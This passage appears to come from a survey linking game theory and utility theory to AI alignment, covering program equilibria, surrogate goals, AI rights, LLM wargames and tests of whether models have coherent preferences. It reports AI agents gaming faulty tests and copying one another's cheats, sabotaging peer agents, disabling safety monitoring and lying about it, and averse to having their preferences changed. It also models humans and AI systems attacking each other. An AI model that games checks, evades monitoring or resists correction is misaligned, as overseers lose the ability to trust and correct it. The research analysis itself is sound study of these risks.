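If both of Tucker's prisoners submit this program, the programs match, so both stay silent and serve one year. If one prisoner submits any other program, the other testifies, and the prisoner who switched serves at least two years. Neither gains by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It makes cooperation stable without repeated play or a court to enforce an agreement, although a pair of programs that always testify is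 also an equilibrium.

A single extra space in the other program's code is enough to make this program defect. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more forgiving program. With a small probability, say 1%, it stays silent without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, and the chain of simulations ends after an average of 100 runs, when one program stays silent without simulating. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that silence.

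Oesterheld's program testifies 99% of the time against an opponent that always testifies, so that opponent serves 1.98 years on average, compared with one year for an opponent that always stays silent. The program therefore rewards any program that cooperates, however it is written.

Both designs require code that another player can read and that actually determines what the agent does. Clifton imagines two robots that show each other their programs and then press buttons, with no proof that the program controls the button. With language models, two developers could check that their models have the same weights, but they would also have to compare the prompts. If the models differ, neither developer can tell from reading billions of weights whether the other's model will keep a promise. Simulating the other model is more practical, if its owner will share a copy.

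### Making threats harmless

A conditional commitment can prevent a conflict, while another approach tries to make conflicts less destructive if they still occur. Clifton's agenda describes Tobias Baumann's proposal of surrogate goals, in which an agent that expects threats starts to act as if it cared about something of no real value. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent can then threaten that instead.

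Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They considered people who let representatives, such as AI systems, play a game for them but cannot predict how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the representatives' instructions that leaves each person at least as well off, however the representatives play.

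In a simple game with payoffs from Clifton's agenda, a threatener wants a target to hand over some resources and threatens to destroy something the target values. If the target's representative treats the destruction of a worthless token exactly as it would treat the real loss, and the threatener's representative threatens the token instead, the game is the same to both representatives, so they should play it the same way. The table gives the real payoffs, with the target's first.

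| What the representatives do | Threat against something valuable | Threat against the token |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −10, −2 | 0, −2 |

The target does better in the last row, and nobody does worse in any row. This holds whether the representatives are reckless or cautious, so the people they represent don't need a theory of how their representatives will bargain.

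It is hard to keep the target's owner from cheating on this arrangement, however. Once the threat is against the token, the owner loses nothing by refusing and 5 by giving in, so the owner would prefer to refuse. This gives the owner a reason to secretly tell the representative to stop caring about the token. A threatener who suspects this will go back to threatening something valuable. Clifton suggests making the token slightly easier to threaten, which gives the threatener a reason to switch but may also attract a few more threats.

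### Trade between humans and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the prisoner's dilemma with humanity as one of the players. They consider AI systems that are as capable as people and have goals people do not share. Humans can attack such a system by shutting it down or retraining it, and it can attack them by taking away their power. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, with the humans' payoff first.

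| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AI systems each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be harmed would change this very little. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from many small trades, which would end if they went to war.

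If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, mutual peace is worth 5 to each. That is more than the 4 from a surprise attack, so mutual peace is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack. With these numbers, each side keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 50%.

One objection is that AI systems may come to need very little from people. If trade adds only 1.2, the 50% limit falls to about 17%. Economists can show that two parties nearly always have something to gain from trading, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking everything. Trade could also make an attack more tempting, because an AI system that earns money can spend it on the means to win. If the payoff from a surprise attack rises above 5, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma again.

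The model also has only two players. A single company might attack while every government wants peace, and no one can sign a treaty for all AI systems. It is unclear who would own the money an AI system earns. Thousands of copies may be running at once with different instructions, and the developer may replace them all within a month. This makes contracts difficult, because they need a party that still exists and has the same goals when payment is due.

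### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had several language models play ten-round games, without a contract, against one another, simple strategies and people. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma but was unforgiving. If its partner defected once and then cooperated again, GPT-4 kept defecting.

GPT-4 did worse when two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. Against a partner who alternated between the two outcomes, it kept choosing its own favorite, even though it could predict the alternation when asked. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. The rules and payoffs had not changed, so no one could have predicted the improvement from the payoff table alone.

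Models newer than GPT-4 (2023) have played harder games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of simulated rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

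The models used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Much of the models' reasoning resembled Schelling's. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when little was at stake, but in more serious moves it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini described its reputation for being unpredictable as an asset. Payne counts this as support for Schelling's theory, but the support is weak because the models had learned from a lot of writing about nuclear strategy and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

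Deadlines made a large difference. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out. An accident turned that campaign into all-out war. Payne suspects that training on human preferences taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gives way under enough pressure.

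A simpler explanation for part of this is that a deadline changes the game, and a player with fixed goals would also take more risks when about to lose for good. Nash expected Alchian and Williams to turn aggressive near the end for a similar reason. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. Still, the results give a practical reason to test a model in more than one setting, since someone who had seen only GPT-5.2's games without a deadline would have thought it harmless.

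### Copies of one model

Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so millions of copies can share the cost of training one model. Game-theoretic recommendations depend on whether these copies count as one player or as millions.

Suppose two copies of a model are Tucker's prisoners, and they make the same choice with probability r. A copy that stays silent can expect to serve

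1 × r + 3 × (1 − r) = 3 − 2r years,

while one that testifies can expect 2r years. Silence gives the shorter sentence if r is above 3/4. Many decision theorists reject this calculation, because one copy's choice is only evidence of what the other will do and has no effect on it. Their objection does not apply to a developer who sets both copies' instructions at once.

Two agents with the same weights can still be hostile opponents if their instructions differ. In Payne's experiment, two copies of Claude playing rival leaders reached nuclear use on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. These were single games in different scenarios, so they do not show which model is more peaceful when it plays against itself.

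AI agents can come into conflict even over unimportant disagreements. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert the same software into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage.

Harsanyi's theory can represent such agents by treating each possible prompt as a type. A player would then need to know which prompts are possible and how likely each one is. That is a reasonable assumption when one company runs all of the agents and wrote their prompts, but much less reasonable when agents meet on the open internet. Harsanyi's players also keep the same type throughout a game, even as they learn, whereas an AI agent reads new text as it works, including messages from other agents, and that text can change what it tries to do.

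Anderson argues that if something in a shared workplace causes one agent to misbehave, its copies are likely to misbehave too, and recommends using monitors from a different model family. During a cyberattack by OpenAI agents in 2026, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were continuing. Anderson acknowledges that the public evidence is incomplete and that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

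### Agents that imitate one another

Players in a game respond to what others do because it affects their own results. Language models may also copy what others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and Vaid counted breaking this rule as cheating. Agents that could not complete the task were to stop and explain why.

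Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labeled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The share of agents that cheated rose for all three models in the table.

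| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even when agents had no cheat to copy, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate varied widely between experiments. Vaid traced much of this variation to one sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When that sentence was included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when it was not.

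An agent with a fixed goal could behave like this. If it wants its work accepted, the label is useful evidence that cheating succeeds. That would also explain why the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. But such an agent should lose interest in a cheat that fails. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

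Vaid suggests that agents also learned how to cheat from the record, since the cheat was the only code they could see that passed the faulty test. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An agent interested only in its own payoff would have no obvious reason to make this distinction, unless the two kinds of code differed in some other way.

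Claude Opus 5.5 did not imitate the cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one experiment cannot establish which company's models are more honest.

The effect also seems to depend heavily on what an agent has just read. All the agents had the same model weights, but those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

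Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find cheats themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

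Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating if they speak up early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single unlabeled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from a teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But a warning was much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

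## Whether language models behave like utility maximizers, 2023–2026

A utility maximizer's preferences are supposed to stay the same when its circumstances change, but whether Vaid's agents cheated depended largely on what they had just read. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether language models have such stable preferences, usually by having them make thousands of choices between two options. Some found almost perfect consistency and others frequent contradictions, partly because they defined contradictions differently.

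### Budget choices by GPT-3.5

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a method that economists developed for studying shoppers. The researchers told GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods in 25 rounds with different prices. In one version, the goods were meat and tomatoes. The other three versions used two risky assets, money today or in a month, and money for the model or for a stranger. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

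The test checks for purchases that contradict each other. Suppose meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, and a shopper buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. The prices then swap, and the shopper buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. The shopper spends 100 points each time, when the other basket would have cost 80. The first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when it contains no such contradiction, either between two purchases or through a longer chain of them.

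The usual score is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which no contradictions remain. The shopper in the example scores 0.8, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.997 and 0.999 in the four versions, while Americans who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

Chen and colleagues then stated the prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". This left every budget unchanged, but the model's average score fell to about 0.9 in three versions of the task and to 0.698 when it divided money with a stranger. Offering eleven ready-made baskets also lowered its scores, to between 0.780 and 0.908. Rewording affected people too, but less. The researchers suspected that the model fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when a question looked unfamiliar. GPT-3.5 is now old, but later studies also found that models were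 consistent within one format but unstable between formats.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known case that language models have utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

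They then fitted a version of Thurstone's 1927 model of noisy comparisons. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one question to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

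The fit improved as models became larger. Preference cycles fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Simple statistical models could also predict the fitted utilities from a language model's internal activity, which is evidence about how the language model works that a representation theorem cannot provide. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

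The utilities came from models' statements about imaginary situations, and some were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed, much as Omohundro predicted, but they were less attracted to outcomes that gave them coercive power, which he would not have expected.

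The method provides little evidence about completeness, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it is unable to compare two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. If a model picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders gives 50%, which looks like indifference. Distinguishing indifference from a gap in the model's preferences would require improving one option slightly and checking whether the 50% changes, as in Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

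### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held despite translation, rephrasing and irrelevant text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task instead. Five models faced the same choices both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, making more than 1.2 million decisions in total.

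The models' broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed much the same across prompts, but rankings within a category often moved. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. These rates are sensitive to small changes in utility because Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives rises with the natural logarithm of N. If the slope is 1 for both countries, a utility gap of 2.3 between American and Japanese lives gives a rate of ten to one, while a gap of 1.4 gives about four to one. Anyone quoting the ten-to-one figure should therefore say which prompt produced it.

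Trhlik and colleagues conclude that these measurements describe a model in a particular context. A defender of fixed preferences could reply that a writer also chooses different examples for an essay and a video without changing values. The objection is reasonable, especially for the video script, in which the model speaks for the user. But it also applies to the question asked without context, since nothing makes that answer more the model's own.

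*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found a similar split between order and strength when twelve models chose between investments with stated returns and risks. A language model scores every possible next word and then selects one by the noisily rational choice rule from the off-switch game, with a setting called temperature controlling the randomness. Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the scores directly as utilities in models whose internals are public.

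Every model was averse to risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But an investment's score could change when it was moved to another place in the list, or when a third investment was added that was plainly worse than one of the others. The second effect contradicts Luce's axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. These shifts rarely changed which investment a model chose unless the model was close to indifferent.

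Language models' moral choices were less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether a single ranking of moral principles could explain the choices of five models in 12 sets of short stories. A ranking could explain a model's choices in 36 of the 60 pairings of model and story set, but the model applied it decisively in only 8 of those. GPT-5.2's choices fit a ranking in 10 of the 12 sets, the most of any model.

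### Testing the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a separate test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

| Axiom | Typical question | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | No decision, or a choice that changes with the order |
| Transitivity | Three options, compared in pairs | A cycle |
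| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10 at varying odds | Switching back and forth as the odds improve |
| Independence | Two lotteries, then the same two mixed with a third | A reversed preference |

Every family of models tested showed violations. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better than those that did not, which often failed even simple tests. With reasoning on, a small model called Qwen3 chose between gambles almost exactly by their average payout, even without being told to.

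The continuity and independence results are weaker evidence about preferences than their labels imply, because those prompts instructed the model to maximize its money, so it can pass by doing arithmetic. One of the independence questions compares a 67% chance of $30 with a 67% chance of $20, where both lotteries otherwise pay $10. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. The question therefore lacks the conflict that makes Allais's gambles hard, in which the safer option has a real attraction.

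Tak and colleagues also tried a simplified version of Ellsberg's experiment. The model could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with an unknown mixture. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. This choice alone does not violate Savage's axioms, since the model might assign a lower probability to drawing red from the other urn. Showing a violation would also require offering a bet on black, because someone who prefers the known urn for both colors cannot be using a single set of probabilities.

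One transcript raises a more basic doubt. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3 reasoned that it was an AI without preferences and should answer "Indifferent", but then it answered "B", the $30.

### Better versions of the same outcome

Some utility function can nearly always be fitted to a fixed list of choices if enough noise is allowed. A harder test is whether the choices extend sensibly to new options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and expanded each into a graded series of seven, with the original in the middle. A series could run, for instance, from a very deep recession to a very mild one. After checks by people and by another AI model, 100 series remained.

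Each model compared every step in a series with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers a moderate recession to some other outcome, it should also prefer a mild recession to that outcome. The share of trials in which it chooses the step over the unrelated outcome should therefore never fall from one step to the next. Shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass this test of strict monotonicity. If the fifth share is 48% instead of 65%, the whole series fails against that outcome. Each model produced 3,000 of these pass-or-fail results. The table gives the percentage that passed for models run both with and without reasoning.

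| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, but the researchers note that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

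When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same series directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time, even without reasoning, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the series. It ranked a mild recession above a moderate one, for example, but did not always keep to that order when it compared each of them with something else.

The test is very strict, however, because one changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail. On average, a steadily rising curve still explained 93% of the variation in a model's choices. The test is also lenient in one respect, because a flat line passes, so a model that always chose the unrelated outcome would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score in the study but also the smallest share of results with a statistically clear upward trend, at 58%. Some of its passes may reflect choices that hardly responded to the series.

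The percentages show that a model can have almost no preference cycles on a fixed list and still contradict itself on small variations, but they do not measure how close each model is to being a utility maximizer. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because training data contain more disagreement about freedom. This is plausible, but only four series covered life and species, and only three covered personal freedom.

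### Bias and variance

The studies discussed so far ask whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead asked whether a capable model that fails will pursue the wrong goal consistently or do something different each time.

They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

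error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used a related formula for multiple-choice questions, and for programming tasks they measured which tests the model's code passed.

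They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder questions need more reasoning, they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

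Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

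Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference is less well supported than their measurements. They define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 12 to 3, but incoherence doubles from one third to two thirds.

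Bias and variance are also measures of error against a correct answer, and most of the tasks have little to do with the model's goals. A student who guesses on a hard exam question will give different answers on different days, even though she wants to pass every time. A model with stable circular preferences would have no variance. Neither a high nor a low score on this measure therefore shows whether a model has a goal.

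Accumulating errors still matter for Omohundro's argument, because an agent needs to stay on course to carry out a long plan. The team found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent cannot average over irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, but it can often check its work before acting.

### Reward and learned goals

Developers train these models with rewards, so one might expect a sufficiently capable model to want reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for a network that outputs actions, each update is

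change in weights = α × R × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely),

where α is the learning rate and R is the reward. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever led to the action. The network need not represent the reward, let alone value it. A Q-learner does estimate future reward, so the argument applies less directly there.

Experiments with simple agents support Turner's distinction. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right".

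*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. Sabotage was much less common when researchers had told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned.

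Turner argues that one has to check what a model learned, because the reward function does not determine it. This allows that training can instill a chosen preference. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its investment choices then matched the targets closely, though the preference was narrow and the task was like the one used for training.

In the bias–variance study's terms, a consistent error can arise in two ways. The model's behavior may differ from what training rewards, as with the coin, or the reward may differ from what the designer wanted, as with the factory owner who mistyped the cost of a repair. Hägele and colleagues believe the second problem hardly arose in their tasks, but they worry that it would be the main source of error wherever the reward is wrong, because more capable models would get better at everything else. Their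 prediction of accidents therefore depends on developers getting the reward roughly right.

### Whose preferences?

Any researcher testing for consistency has to decide which choices belong to the same agent. Language models learn from text by millions of people, and many researchers think that a model learns to imitate many characters and takes on one in each conversation. Ajayi and colleagues review experiments suggesting that these personas correspond to stable patterns inside the network and are more than a surface style.

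A persona can completely change a model's preferences. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act as someone who felt mildly afraid, it never gambled, whatever the odds. In its reasoning, the model treated fear as part of the user's instructions. One could say that its preferences had changed, or that it still had a single preference, to do what the user asked.

Under the second description, in which an outcome includes the prompt, a single utility function can still fit the model's choices. "Take the safe $5 when told to be afraid" and "take the gamble otherwise" can both have a high utility. But any pattern of behavior then fits some utility function, as with Shah's twitching robot, and the function does not predict what the model will do under a new prompt.

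Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the proposal for AI contract rights, doubts that the underlying model can be a rational agent. His *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that choosing the most likely description of an action differs from choosing the best action, and that this guarantees intransitive preferences. Arrow's voting cycle shows how such preferences can arise. Suppose a model gives a probability of one third to each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If it gives the likelier answer when asked to compare two options, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

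Goldstein's argument assumes that the probabilities reflect what the sentences mean and that the model remains uncertain about which option is better. A model that is confident in one ranking avoids the cycle, which may be why cycles are rare in practice. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, found no cycle in 99.78% of the triples of teaching scenarios that GPT-5.1 compared.

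Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of a single conversation, which can read its earlier choices and stay consistent with them. Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps, never to take something worse than an option already turned down, needs a record of earlier choices. A trader could still exploit a bank's AI system by opening a new conversation for every trade, and the bank would lose money even though no single conversation contained a contradiction.

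### Training models to be coherent

If models contradict themselves, developers could train them not to. The MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a way to do this in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). He points out that representation theorems let a developer test whether a model's choices fit some objective without knowing what that objective should be, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

Savage's axioms cover every conceivable act, so they are impossible to check. Andrews instead uses three theorems that apply to a finite set of answers and turns each into a penalty that is zero when the answers are coherent.

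- Beliefs: Bruno de Finetti's theorem states that probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets guarantees a loss. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked.
- Preferences: Afriat's theorem covers budget choices like those of GPT-3.5. The penalty is 1 minus the consistency score, so it would be 0.2 for the shopper in the example.
- Both together: a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito shows when investment choices fit one set of probabilities and one utility function for money.

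As an example of the first penalty, suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60%. A bettor can sell it two tickets for 30 cents each, one that pays 50 cents if it rains and one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The bettor collects 60 cents and pays out 50 whatever happens, so the model loses 10 cents. The two stakes add up to a dollar, which makes the penalty 0.1.

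Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a forecaster and an investor played by the same model should agree. A model could therefore pass the tests in every role even if its roles contradicted one another. The choice of role also affects the result. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that models made less consistent budget choices in specialist roles such as "economist".

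Andrews proposed the method but did not train a model with it. He found no earlier study that had applied the third test to a language model. Others have trained models to make more consistent forecasts, which suggests that the method could work. But Andrews stresses that a model's preferences can be coherent and still be terrible. Penalizing every inconsistency could also remove useful behavior. Expected utility theory rules out Ellsberg's caution about unknown odds, and Thornley's shutdown designs depend on an agent having no preference between some options. A developer would therefore need to decide which axioms a model should satisfy before training it.

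### Agents that work for a day or more

Almost all of these studies used questions that a model can answer in a few seconds, or at most after a few pages of reasoning. Developers now give models much longer tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

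A model's choice between two described outcomes gives little information about what it will do during a day's work. That work involves thousands of actions, most of which nobody describes as a choice between values. The model has to notice that a choice matters, remember what it was trying to do, and recover from its mistakes. It may also act against its stated preferences. Even on the open questions in Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models often did not choose the option with the highest fitted utility.

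Recent incidents show how hard it is to infer a goal from what an agent does. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

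These agents removed an obstacle, and one of them covered it up, so their behavior was not simply incoherent. But it has several possible explanations. An agent might disable monitoring because it wanted only to finish its task and the monitoring got in the way, or because it wanted to escape oversight. It could also copy a pattern from its training without either aim. These explanations predict different behavior in other situations. When monitoring does not interfere with the task, an agent that wants only to finish should leave it alone, while one that wants to escape oversight should still disable it.

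To tell them apart, researchers need to repeat long tasks while changing what the agent could gain from misbehaving. Vaid changed this gain on short tasks by letting agents see cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

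## How much the Cold War origin explains

Alignment researchers described advanced AI as a utility maximizer long before anyone could test whether language models behave like one. Several historians trace this picture of a rational agent to the Cold War. If they are right, alignment research may have inherited assumptions better suited to nuclear strategy than to the study of AI.

### Reason without judgment

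In 1952 Merrill Flood, who had helped run the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, tried game theory on his three teenage children. He offered a babysitting job to whoever would do it for the least money, and allowed them to form coalitions, so they could have kept the price high and shared the pay. After a week they had not reached an agreement, and the winning bid was 90 cents. Flood compared their mistake to that of nations at war that cannot compromise.

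Paul Erickson and five colleagues argue in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* that in the two decades after 1945, American researchers came to see reason as following rules so precise that nobody needs judgment to apply them. One definition could then cover teenagers, firms, computers and superpowers. Erickson and colleagues do not claim that these researchers formed a school. Simon opposed the economists' insistence on optimizing, Schelling doubted that zero-sum games were much use for strategy, and even Morgenstern wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict. But the researchers shared the assumption that rationality, however defined, could be written as an algorithm.

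Algorithms are ancient. But Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, concluded from his work that even complex calculation takes little intelligence. People of his time usually contrasted reason with mechanical rule-following, so treating rule-following as the core of reason was a real change.

Van Dongen (2014), in *The historical contingency of rationality*, objects that the book barely explains why the change happened. Military money explains much of it, but not why officials expected game theory to help in a war room when it had so few practical successes. Van Dongen compares von Neumann with the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged governments to share nuclear knowledge and negotiate, and lost his access to them. A committee under von Neumann recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, and officials kept asking for his advice. Van Dongen suggests,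 only as a hypothesis, that they may have liked von Neumann's conclusions more than his methods. Two careers are too few to test this.

### Agents without minds

Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, makes the stronger claim that game theory contains a model of agency suited to conflict and leaves no distinction between people and machines. A computable procedure is a finite list of exact instructions that always gives the same result from the same inputs and can be followed without being understood. If acting rationally means following such a procedure, a computer can do it as well as a person. Amadae quotes the historian Philip Mirowski, who argues in his 2002 book on economics and the computer that computers made it common to think of the mind as a machine. Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, calls Mirowski's account detailed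 and sometimes polemical.

The point about machines is correct, and it helps explain how Omohundro could apply a theorem about human preferences to AI. Amadae regards the lack of understanding as a loss, but for alignment it is partly an advantage, because researchers can ask what a machine will do without first settling whether it understands anything. They also risk carrying over features of the economists' human agent that a machine may lack, such as a single self that lasts from one decision to the next.

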